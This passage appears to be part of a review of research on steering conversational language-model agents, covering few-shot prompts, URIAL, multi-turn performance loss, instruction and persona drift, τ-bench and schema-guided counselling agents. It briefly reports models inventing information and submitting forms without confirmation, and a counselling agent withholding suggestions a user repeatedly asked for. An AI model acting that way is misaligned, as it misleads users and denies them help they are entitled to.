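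A third test shows that reply-by-reply scores can mislead. The model had to lead a conversation towards a target topic that the user didn't know about. When judged on a single reply, ChatGPT was better than the trained systems at picking the next topic. In longer simulated conversations, it reached easy targets over 95% of the time, usually within three turns, but it changed the subject abruptly. Raters gave these conversations 0.97 out of 2 for coherence, compared with 1.42 for an older trained system that reached the target much less often.

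### Later tests of emotional support

The 2023 version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and many current models reason before they reply without being told to. *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related method in which the model names an emotion and a strategy, then writes a reply to fit them. In emotional support, raters scored these replies higher than those from a plain prompt or ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and removing either the emotion or the strategy made the replies worse. With GPT-4o, replies from every kind of prompt scored higher than the original human replies.

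Yet models did very badly in a later test that counted how often they chose the same strategies as the human supporters. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used a standard dataset of 1,300 conversations with eight strategy labels. In that dataset, 17.7% of the human supporters' turns combine two or more strategies, such as reassuring someone and then asking a question, whereas most earlier work had assumed one per turn. A model's reply counted as a match only if it had the same strategies in the same order.

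| Model | Exact matches with the human's strategies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 12.85% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 15.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on one strategy per turn | 25.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best fine-tuned version | 33.53% |

GPT-5 matched the human supporters' choice of strategy in about 16 of 2,389 turns. Picking one of the eight strategies at random would match about 10% of the time, so GPT-5 must have been doing something systematically different from the human supporters. It may have put several strategies into nearly every turn, since its replies also differed in length from the human ones much more than any other model's did.

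This measure can't show whether that made it a worse supporter. A supporter who asks a question where the recorded one offered reassurance may be doing just as well. Even the best fine-tuned model, which was trained partly on reasoning written by GPT-5 and other models and rewarded for matching the human sequence, disagreed with the humans two times out of three. The low score does matter to a designer whose service has its own way of supporting people. A capable model with a prompt like these won't necessarily follow it, even if raters like the replies.

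### Examples that turn a raw model into an assistant

The broadest use of example conversations was to make a raw language model behave like an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the Anthropic researchers wrote it without much planning. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and a toxicity detector flagged less of their output. The models had apparently generalised from the character in the examples to new situations.

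Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would make the long prompt unnecessary, but it would teach the model something different. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list does not start out expecting 64. Askell and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model, *p_θ*, to predict text without the prompt *C* as the original, *p₀*, predicted it with the prompt:

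*L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )*

Context distillation moves the effect of the prompt's examples into the model's weights. *D_KL* measures how far the distilled model's predictions are from the prompted model's. Crowd workers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little. A prompt with only one conversation also did worse than the full prompt. The researchers expected prompting to have limits, partly because a model that imitates an honest assistant may also imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

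Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used only three examples. They had compared raw models with versions trained to be assistants and found that, for 78% of the tokens in the assistant's replies, the raw model ranked the same token first. Most of the larger differences were in style, such as "Thank", "However" and safety warnings. Their prompt, URIAL, therefore concentrated on style. Its 1,011 tokens contained a set of rules and three sample answers that opened warmly, went through the points in order and ended with a summary.

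GPT-4 scored the replies to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for its instruction-trained version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored slightly higher than its trained version, but Llama-2-7B scored lower. Lin and colleagues wrote that the method could also handle longer conversations, but the evidence they gave was a case study.

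Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested this on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a user makes a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Trained version, first | Trained version, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
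| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL did reasonably well on the first answer but much worse on the second. Its three examples each had one question and one answer, with no follow-up. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more single-turn examples made second answers worse, eventually worse than those of the raw model with no examples, while first answers stopped improving after about 10 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning on the same examples improved both answers, so the harm came from putting them in the prompt. This is the best evidence so far for the worry about the coaching prompt, whose three examples all come from the start of a conversation.

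Zhao and colleagues also tried shuffling the answers among the questions. With six examples, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13, far below its score with no examples (6.25). Min's experiments had suggested that mismatched labels do little harm in classification. Keeping three answers without their questions made little difference (6.83 against 6.95). The answers alone were enough to convey the style, but mismatched pairs seem to have led the model to ignore what the user asked.

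Some of URIAL's success did not come from its examples. Mistral-7B (v0.2) scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with them, using the same decoding settings. Current models don't need a prompt like this to act as assistants, but the warning about follow-ups still applies.

### The same problem alone and in a conversation

Steering an agent into a conversational role can also make it worse at reasoning. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, gave eight models 800 travel problems in two forms. In one, the model got only the problem and its data. In the other, it played a travel assistant partway through a conversation, and the problem was the user's latest question. The earlier turns were fixed, so this was also a test of a single reply.

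Seven of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 when given the problems alone. All eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse in conversation. In one case, the user wanted the last train that would arrive before sunset, which the prompt gave as 19:57. The model found the right train when given only the problem, but as a travel assistant it put sunset at 9:20 pm and recommended a train arriving at 9:27.

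Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Spreading the bare problem over several turns lowered scores, and merging the conversation into a single message raised them, so much of the drop came from using multiple turns. Adding the assistant's role to the bare problem lowered scores for about half the models. Removing the tools often raised scores. In conversation, the models gave shorter replies and often answered before giving their reasons. Telling them to take more time when a question needed reasoning helped some models, but a large gap remained between their scores in conversation and on the bare problem.

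These models are about a year old. The researchers left out models that reason separately before replying, which they considered too slow and expensive for this kind of service, and they didn't try few-shot prompts. Examples in which the assistant works through a timetable before answering might help, but the short, friendly replies that designers usually choose as examples could easily make the problem worse.

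## Whole conversations with simulated users

In the reply-by-reply tests, someone else had written the conversation up to the model's turn, but in a complete conversation the model writes all of the agent's turns. It has to start exercises as well as continue them, change course when needed, and keep to its method when the only earlier agent turns it can copy are its own. Its habits can also reinforce themselves, as the repeated "Roger" did in the air traffic test.

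Somebody has to play the other side, and in most of these experiments that is a simulated user.

### Ten moves in a therapy session

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of continuing a session and leading one. The team at Sword Health worked with clinical psychologists to define ten "moves", which are strategy labels for what a therapist's turn can do. The labels depend on a turn's purpose, not its grammar. "What evidence supports that idea?" is a question, but it counts as a challenge because it tests a belief. A turn with two purposes gets two labels.

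Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the labels applied them to 868 therapist turns from 19 recorded human sessions. Agreement between pairs of psychologists averaged 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed fairly well on when the therapist was asking for information (0.71) but poorly on when the therapist was supporting change (0.19), so differences in some of the rarer moves may be noise. A language model labelled the rest of the data, and its agreement with the psychologists (0.64) was about the same as their agreement with each other.

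Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra then played the therapist in two ways. In replayed sessions, each model read a human session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In simulated sessions, each model talked with a simulated patient from start to finish. The table gives the share of turns containing each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | What the therapist does | Human clinicians | Models, replayed sessions | Models, own sessions |
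|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks for information or detail | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or sums up | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill in the session | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how something works in general | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Action planning | Turns a goal into a next step | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
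| Challenge | Tests a belief or assumption | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Interpretation | Offers a new idea about a cause or pattern | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Goal setting | Agrees on what to work on | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Process alignment | Checks or repairs how the session is going | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Support for change | Strengthens hope or reasons for change | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

In replayed sessions, the models asked for information more than twice as often as the clinicians. In one session, a client said her marriage had ended and that she felt depressed and anxious. The human therapist suggested they start with the depression. In 14 of their 16 attempts at that turn, the models only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce was.

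The skill-building figures best show why whole conversations matter. The models taught skills almost as often as the clinicians in replayed sessions, but practically never in their own. An exercise usually takes several turns, and the models would continue one that a human had begun but hardly ever began one themselves, which a test of single replies would have missed completely.

Baldo and colleagues suggest that the excess of questions comes from training models to be assistants. The prompt may also have contributed. It limited the models to two sentences per turn and one action at a time (asking a question, reflecting or proposing a focus), and it explicitly allowed a turn to consist of a single question. Teaching a skill wasn't among the listed actions and is hard to do in two sentences. Every model had the same prompt, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

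The models also differed from human therapists in when they planned actions. In one human session, the therapist planned an action 42% of the way through, spent about 55 turns mostly asking questions, and returned to planning near the end. In one of GLM's sessions, the model proposed a ten-minute sketch about halfway through, then kept returning to the plan, setting a day for the sketch and adding a call to the doctor.

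### Offering the moves as tools

Baldo and colleagues next tried to bring the models closer to the clinicians without any training. They turned each move into a tool, in the same sense as in function calling, and required the model to call at least one before every reply. For comparison, they put the same descriptions of the moves in the system prompt. They measured the distance from the clinicians as the average gap between the model's share of each move, *mᵢ*, and the clinicians' share, *hᵢ*, over *n* labels:

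*D = (1/n) Σᵢ |mᵢ − hᵢ|*

| Model | No list of moves | Moves in the system prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.3 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Average | 7.8 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

The tools roughly halved the distance, while the list in the prompt had little effect. The tools probably worked better because a required call makes the model choose a move before it writes anything, whereas it can reply without using a list. Deng's prompts for clarifying questions had worked similarly, by making ChatGPT choose an action first.

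The tools also made the models more likely to choose the clinician's move at a given turn. Baldo and colleagues sampled four replies per turn and counted a success if at least one matched, which is a generous measure because a real patient gets only one reply. The success rate rose from 55% to 63% when a reply had to match a move that most of the psychologists had assigned, and from 66% to 73% when it could match a move that any of them had assigned. Across the comparisons, the gain was 7 to 9 points.

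Much of the improvement seems to be confined to replayed sessions. When the same formula is applied to the three models' average shares, the result falls from about 8.3 to 4.5 points in replayed sessions, but only from 5.8 to 4.8 in the sessions the models led. In the sessions they led, skill building rose only from 0.3% to 1.9% of turns, so although the tools gave the models a better choice of next move, the models still rarely started an exercise. Interpretation stayed at 14.3%, about four times the clinicians' rate, and questions fell only from 46.0% to 43.2%.

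Baldo and colleagues did not measure outcomes, so none of this shows whether patients would do better, and they don't claim that the clinicians' mix of moves is the right one. The clinicians also spoke face to face, mostly in cognitive and behavioural therapy, while the models produced text.

### Giving the model a script

A menu of moves leaves the order of the session to the model. *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024) fixed the order with a script for an "AI therapist". The script is similar to Mehri and Eskenazi's schema graph, but each step is a section with several tasks that can take many turns, so the model can answer an unexpected remark and then return to its tasks. The test script had eight sections, which led from a greeting through the patient's problem to one of three exercises and a goodbye. Each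 section specified which sections could follow it.

At every turn, the system has to decide whether the current section is finished, choose the next one if it is, and write a reply. One version did all three in a single model output, while the other used a separate model call for each step. Both used GPT-4o mini, and each held 50 conversations with simulated patients based on five published case examples. The patients were prompted to occasionally challenge the therapist's advice. GPT-4o then checked whether each section was really finished and whether the reply after each switch made sense.

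| Measure | Single model | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Section was finished when the system moved on | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| First reply in the new section made sense | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| The script allowed the new section | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| Time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The first row looks bad for both versions. Wasenmüller and colleagues read the cases and found no clear failures, only an agent that followed its instructions a little loosely to keep the conversation natural. They may be too lenient, and Wasenmüller co-founded a company that makes a mental-health chatbot. GPT-4o flagged specific problems, such as the therapist ending without summing up the session, or moving on before the patient had confirmed a summary of the problem. Whether such a departure matters depends on why the task was in the script.

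The third row is easier to explain. In over 80% of the forbidden switches, the system went straight from offering exercises to ending the session, almost always because the patient wanted none of the exercises or wanted to stop. The script had no route for a patient who says no, the same weakness as a bank's schema graph with no node for a stolen card. The single model more often did what the patient wanted, which is hard to count as a mistake, while separate calls more often followed the script.

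### Choosing a strategy at every turn

*StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers each turn of simulated motivational interviewing. One language model plays a client, a therapist and a manager. The manager classifies the client's last remark as for change, against it or neutral, then picks a strategy label, such as an open question, and the therapist writes a reply to match. The team generated 6,000 conversations with six fairly small models, including GPT-5 Nano.

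They compared the therapist's mix of strategies with a recommended mix of 50% reflections, 25% questions, 20% input such as information or advice, and 5% other turns. The score is

*adherence = exp(−D_KL)*

where *D_KL* again measures how far apart two distributions are, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.81 with the labels and 0.64 without them. The labels therefore did steer the overall mix.

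They were much less successful at controlling the details. Guidelines for motivational interviewing also recommend that more than 70% of questions be open and that reflections outnumber questions by at least two to one. None of the six models met both targets. GPT-5 Nano made 3.6 reflections for every question, but only 6.9% of its questions were open. Llama 3.1 asked 91.8% open questions but made only one reflection for every ten questions. A designer who checked only the overall mix would miss that almost all of GPT-5 Nano's questions were closed.

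### Instructions that fade

An agent's instructions may have less effect as the conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and one to sound joyful. At each round, they also asked one copy a test question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed that copy's prompt. Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds and even began to adopt the other copy's instruction.

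Li and colleagues traced this partly to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. If *αₜ,ᵢ* is the weight on token *i* when the model writes token *t*, then the system prompt's share is

*π(t) = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ, for all tokens i in the system prompt*

The share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Compliance fell with it, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. However, two remedies that increased the prompt's influence both helped. One repeated the system prompt before the user's messages, and the other increased the attention weights directly.

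Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024), in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, found a similar problem with strategy labels. They cut off recorded conversations at points between the 5th and 23rd turns and asked a model for one more reply that used a given strategy. This tests single replies, but later in the conversation than most such tests do. With the usual prompt layout, Llama 2 used the right strategy only 14.4% of the time, and its replies became more generic as the conversations got longer. The researchers then moved everything except the last message into the system prompt. Accuracy rose to 76.5% when the strategy came after the conversation history and 71.5% when it came before. Llama 3, a newer model, followed 59.4% of the strategies with the usual layout.

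Other failures come from the model's own earlier replies. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks such as coding and maths problems into pieces. In one maths problem, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later reveals how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got everything at once. Putting all the pieces in a single message caused almost no loss, so the drop came from spreading them over several turns rather than from how they were worded.

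They ran each task ten times. A model's "aptitude" was its score in the best tenth of runs, and its "unreliability" was the gap between its best and worst tenths. Spreading the task over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then stick to it. A coach could make the same mistake by deciding at the second turn that the woman's problem is her workload, then fitting everything she says about her father into that explanation.

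Repeating earlier information recovered only part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received all the information at once and 59.1 when the information was spread over several turns. The score rose to 65.3 when the user repeated everything so far at every turn. A single recap at the end raised it to 76.6, but a real system can't predict which turn will be the last. A dialogue state in the prompt gives the model a similar running recap, which may be a good reason to keep one even in a conversation with no fixed slots.

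### Tests on newer models

The problem persists in models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-4o. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the test with split tasks on five models, and all of them did worse, by very different amounts. Models that did better on the complete task weren't necessarily more robust in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that retrieve documents before answering and found that at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a spread-out request as they would answer the complete one, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance.

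Researchers agree less on the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. This would suggest improving the agent's understanding of the user before its reasoning.

The loss also appears with real patients' questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the first follow-up. Part of this drop may be because follow-up questions are harder, rather than because the conversation is longer.

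Roles fade too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Over 28 turns, the symptoms in the student's remarks drifted from their initial level. The researchers compared several remedies in 1,200 conversations:

| What the model received during the conversation | Reduction in drift |
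|---|---|
| The full description of the student again | 35–38% |
| A two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had drifted | 87% |

Repeating the description only after drift appeared worked no better than repeating it on a fixed schedule. The tailored instructions did far better than either, but they had an advantage because the second model that wrote them had seen the student's scores on the same questionnaire used to measure drift. The designer of a work coach could do something similar by counting strategy labels and telling the model that its last five turns were all questions. That would correct the mix of strategies but might not improve the coaching.

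The direction of drift depends on where the agent starts. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas became milder over 100 turns and cold ones became warmer, both moving towards the models' usual manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured the internal activity of three models playing the ordinary assistant and found that they left that role most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while conversations about coding generally stayed stable. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in much longer coding sessions, with large differences among 23 models. Restating the instructions restored the assistant's manner, but summarising the earlier conversation to save space didn't reliably do so. Repeating the method at intervals is therefore a sensible precaution for a counselling service, though the designer would have to test how much the chosen model needs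 it.

### Keeping to a written service policy

It is easier to judge whether an agent follows its instructions in customer service, where the policy is explicit and software can check the result. τ-bench, the standard benchmark for this, gives an agent a written policy, tools and a simulated customer. Its 165 tasks involve retail orders and airline reservations (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). To succeed, the agent must leave the database in exactly the right state and tell the customer everything the task requires.

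The newer τ²-bench adds a telecom service in which the customer must carry out some of the steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the agent to make a correct change and others require it to refuse. The refusals are a useful test of steering because a model trained to be helpful has to disappoint the customer. But the customer's resistance is much simpler than the kind a counsellor meets, because the policy determines who is right.

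τ-bench also measures consistency. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that its measure, *pass^k*, looks at repeated trials of a task instead of one. It counts a success only if the agent gets all *k* attempts right. Baldo and colleagues' measure, usually written *pass@k*, needs just one success among *k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

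*pass^k = pᵏ*
*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.8 and four independent attempts, the chance of succeeding every time is 41%, and the chance of succeeding at least once is 99.8%. An airline needs an agent that succeeds every time, since every customer with the same problem should get the same treatment. A counselling service needs similar consistency for its safety rules, but not for its reflections, where four different replies could all be good.

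High scores on τ-bench would still need careful interpretation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that later audits found faults in the tasks and scoring of the original τ-bench.

### Problems with simulated users

That paper also had real people play the customer in the same 165 tasks and found that simulated customers behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins for human users. One known fault is that they cooperate too readily, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". Researchers have responded with simulated users that insist, manipulate or act in bad faith, but prompting them to be difficult doesn't make them difficult in the ways real people are.

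The prompt for the simulated patient in *Move by Move* required it to send at least 40 messages, cover at least four topics, express doubts about the therapist's suggestions and refuse to let the session end early. A real patient might have left after answering a dozen questions without getting any help. The experiment couldn't show this, though it is the most likely harm of asking too many questions. Simulated users can also write too much. In one comparison, a simulated client wrote about three times as much per turn as real people, which makes it easy for a counsellor to find something to reflect.

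Unlike real users, Laban and Hayashi's simulated user always revealed everything the model needed by the end of the conversation. They think the losses in real conversations are probably larger than the ones they measured.

Using a language model as the judge can add another error. In *StoryMI*, GPT-5 Nano and two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 conversations on the same scales. The model's scores correlated moderately with the experts' for depth (0.33) and progress (0.36). The correlation was close to zero for empathy and for adherence to motivational interviewing, although the experts largely agreed with each other about adherence.

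Simulated users can also drift. If cold personas become warmer over a long conversation, a simulated drinker who starts out defensive may become agreeable by the fortieth turn whatever the counsellor does. Researchers could check for this by running the same simulated drinker against an agent that only says "I see" and counting how often he still decides to drink less.

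## Experiments with people

Real people get bored, ask for help the designer didn't plan to give, and decide for themselves whether a conversation was useful, which simulated users rarely do. They are also expensive to recruit, so most of these experiments had about ten to fifty people per agent, with one session each.

### A yardstick from task-oriented dialogue

When a conversation has a definite task, a schema backed by a program can make a very large difference. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Genie, a Stanford system that leaves even fewer decisions to the language model than AnyTOD. The designer writes a worksheet for each task, with a type and a description for every field, much like the restaurant schema. A field can also have a condition for when to ask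 about it and an action to run once it has a value. For instance, at a university help desk, Genie asks about enrolment problems only if the student has chosen troubleshooting.

Each turn has three steps. A language model translates the user's remark into a few lines of code that update the dialogue state. A program runs the code, looks up anything the user has asked about, and works out a list of acts, such as "report this result" or "ask for this field". A language model then puts those acts into words. In one example, a student chooses a course and asks whether it can count for more than three units. The program looks up the answer and finds that the number of units is still empty, so the agent replies that the course can count for up to five units and asks whether the student would like that.

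In the experiment, 62 people booked a restaurant, submitted a help-desk ticket or enrolled in two courses. Each person used either Genie or GPT-4 Turbo with function calling, a setup similar to FnCTOD. Both agents could search the same data.

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo with function calling | Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 54.5% completed | 91.6% completed |
| Help-desk ticket | 0.0% | 80.0% |
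| Course enrolment | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| All three | 21.8% | 82.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo invented information in 16 of 31 conversations and submitted forms too early, without asking for confirmation. It also followed the designer's policy less well as conversations went on. Its accuracy fell by about 43%, compared with 8% for Genie, whose models receive the current dialogue state and only the latest exchange.

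Each agent had only about ten users per task. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model now, so the gap would probably be smaller today. But the program seems to have mattered more than the model. Genie with the small GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4 Turbo alone in each of three difficult domains from a later version of the STAR dataset. In the help-desk task, Genie had the familiar problem of being unable to continue when users refused to give a required piece of information. These refusals caused about a fifth of its errors in interpreting what users said.

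### Collecting a health diary by conversation

An interview about last night's sleep has slots to fill, like a booking, but a good interviewer also responds to the answers, as a coach would. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of GPT-3 chatbots that asked about sleep, food, work and exercise. The prompt listed four or five slots for each topic but included no example conversations, and no program checked which slots were still empty. Across 374 conversations with 48 people, the chatbots filled 79% of the slots.

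The researchers varied two parts of the prompt. The slots appeared either as a blank form ("Breakfast", "Lunch" and so on, each with an empty space) or in an ordinary sentence. Half of the prompts also described the agent as someone who always shows empathy and engages the customer in conversation.

| Layout of the slots | With the empathy instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank form | 83% filled | 77% filled |
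| Ordinary sentence | 72% filled | 83% filled |

Asking for empathy made the agent worse at its job when the prompt used the sentence layout. This agent wrote the longest replies and made the most general remarks, and required questions made up a smaller share of the turns than with any other prompt. The blank form seems to have kept the empathetic agent on task, although each prompt had only 12 users.

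The order of the slots also affected coverage. The agents covered the first slot in 90.3% of conversations but omitted the last slot for sleep and for work about 40% of the time. A current model would surely handle a list of five items better than GPT-3 did, but the omissions illustrate the difference between a schema that a model only reads and one that a program enforces, since Genie would have kept asking about the empty field.

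The users made up their answers from a cheerful or gloomy outline, such as a good or bad night's sleep. The agents filled significantly fewer slots in the gloomy conversations. This is a concern for coaching, because people usually seek it when something is going badly.

### Two ways to steer a counsellor

The closest comparison of schemas and few-shot prompts outside task-oriented dialogue is Zeng and Nakano's experiment on motivational interviewing. Their schema has four types of frame:

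- A goal frame records what the person wants.
- A problem frame has slots for the details of a problem, the harm it does and why the person feels a need to improve it.
- An experience frame records what the person has already tried, and with what effect.
- A plan frame records a proposed change and how confident the person is of making it.

A conversation has one goal frame and as many of the other frames as it needs. If a man wants to lose weight, the system might open one problem frame for eating too much and another for exercising too little, then link a plan to the problem it addresses.

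GPT-4o updates the frames after each message, using ten worked examples in its prompt. It sometimes dropped a frame or recorded the same thing twice, so ordinary software compares its output with the previous state and merges only the changes.

Next, the model chooses a strategy, which consists of an intent (question, affirmation, reflection, summary or other), the frames the reply should refer to, and any missing information it should try to get. For example, the strategy might be to ask what effect an earlier diet had. To guide the choice of strategy, the system retrieves the five most similar moments from sessions with professional counsellors, each labelled with the strategy the counsellor used. GPT-4o then writes a reply of no more than two sentences.

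The few-shot agent also used GPT-4o, with five excerpts from professional sessions in its prompt. Each excerpt had 15 remarks followed by the counsellor's next reply. Of the two remaining agents in the comparison, one followed several hundred rules that a model had derived from professional sessions, and the other kept the frames but had no strategy step.

Zeng and Nakano recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and divided them into eight groups of 24. Each of the four agents talked with one group about diet and with another about anything its members wanted to change. Each participant had to send at least 20 messages. Four trained coders then labelled the agents' sentences, with moderate agreement (0.60). They counted a sentence as breaking the method if it confronted the user or tried to persuade without permission. The table combines both kinds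 of conversation and adds figures for professional counsellors.

| Measure | Few-shot | Learned rules | Frames, no strategy step | Frames and strategy | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that broke the method | 9.8% | 5.8% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Sentences that informed, advised or confronted | 64.9% | 30.6% | 37.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| Questions, as a share of sentences | 5.7% | 15.3% | 36.4% | 44.6% | about 22% |
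| Reflections per question | 1.06 | 1.76 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 1.94 |

(The professionals' share of questions is an estimate from their other figures.)

The full schema-guided agent never broke the method in this way. The few-shot agent gave information or advice in almost two-thirds of its sentences, although its examples came from professionals who rarely did so. Much of this advice answered requests, which the method allows. The agent's earlier advice may also have served as examples.

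With the frames but no strategy step, the agent broke the method more often than the few-shot agent did and asked nearly four questions for every reflection. In the terms used for booking agents, it had a dialogue state but no policy. An accurate record of somebody's problems is evidently not enough for a model to work out how a counsellor would respond to them.

### Where the schema-guided agent fell short

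The full agent still asked roughly twice as many questions as the professionals, much as models had in *Move by Move*. It made about nine or ten reflections per conversation, compared with fewer than three for the few-shot agent, but this was slightly less than one reflection per question, and SAMHSA advises at least two. Only 35.5% of its reflections added meaning to what the person had said, compared with 52.3% for the professionals. The schema may encourage this pattern, because an empty slot gives the agent something to ask about, while nothing in the frames prompts a deeper reflection.

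The schema-guided agent's questions suited the purpose better. About 18% of its sentences were questions designed to bring out reasons for change or concrete plans, compared with 1% for the few-shot agent. Motivational interviewing aims to elicit "change talk", statements by the client in favour of changing. In the diet conversations, users made 3.96 such statements per session with the schema-guided agent and 1.96 with the few-shot agent. When people could choose any topic, however, users averaged 3.88 with both agents.

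About 80% of change talk with the few-shot agent followed advice, compared with no more than 3.2% with the schema-guided agent and just over 1% with the professionals. The professionals drew out far more change talk, over 20 statements per session, though their conversations were spoken and people say more aloud than they type.

Yet users of the few-shot agent reported feeling the most motivated to change. Zeng and Nakano attribute this to overreliance, meaning that people like an assistant that thinks for them. They cite earlier research in which people gave the lowest ratings to systems that made them think harder. They may be right, but their experiment didn't test this explanation. Nobody checked whether the advice was bad, or whether people who made their own plans were more likely to carry them out.

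Two of the published conversations suggest another explanation. In one, a mother asked the few-shot agent how to make her meals more filling so that she would stop snacking. It suggested a boiled egg at breakfast, and she said she could try that. They then did the same for lunch and dinner. She had already decided to change and wanted practical ideas, whereas motivational interviewing is for people who are unsure about changing.

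In the other, a self-employed user wanted to practise conversation more regularly. The schema-guided agent kept answering requests for ideas with questions or reflections, and twice in quick succession it repeated the plan to practise for five to ten minutes a day. The user asked for ideas or an opinion at least seven times before the agent offered a suggestion, which was to reward each practice session, for example with a favourite activity. The agent then went back to asking questions, and the user turned the idea into a good plan to put off enjoyable activities until after practice. The coding scheme allows advice when the client has given permission, and this user had asked for it repeatedly, so the agent was stricter than the method requires.

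### How fair the comparison is

Both agents used examples, so the experiment did not purely compare schemas with examples. The schema-guided agent had ten for updating the frames and five retrieved ones for choosing each strategy. The few-shot agent's examples showed only what was said, while the schema-guided agent's also showed the decisions behind a counsellor's replies. The schema-guided agent had to make such a decision itself before writing anything.

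The prompts differed in another way that favoured the schema. The schema-guided agent's prompt named motivational interviewing and set out an order for the conversation, from the person's problems and past efforts to ideas for improvement and then their feasibility. The few-shot prompt didn't name the method and only told the model to learn from examples of how a counsellor might respond. One added sentence saying that counsellors should draw out the client's own ideas might have prevented much of the few-shot agent's advice, so the experiment is better evidence against using examples without instructions than against using examples in general.

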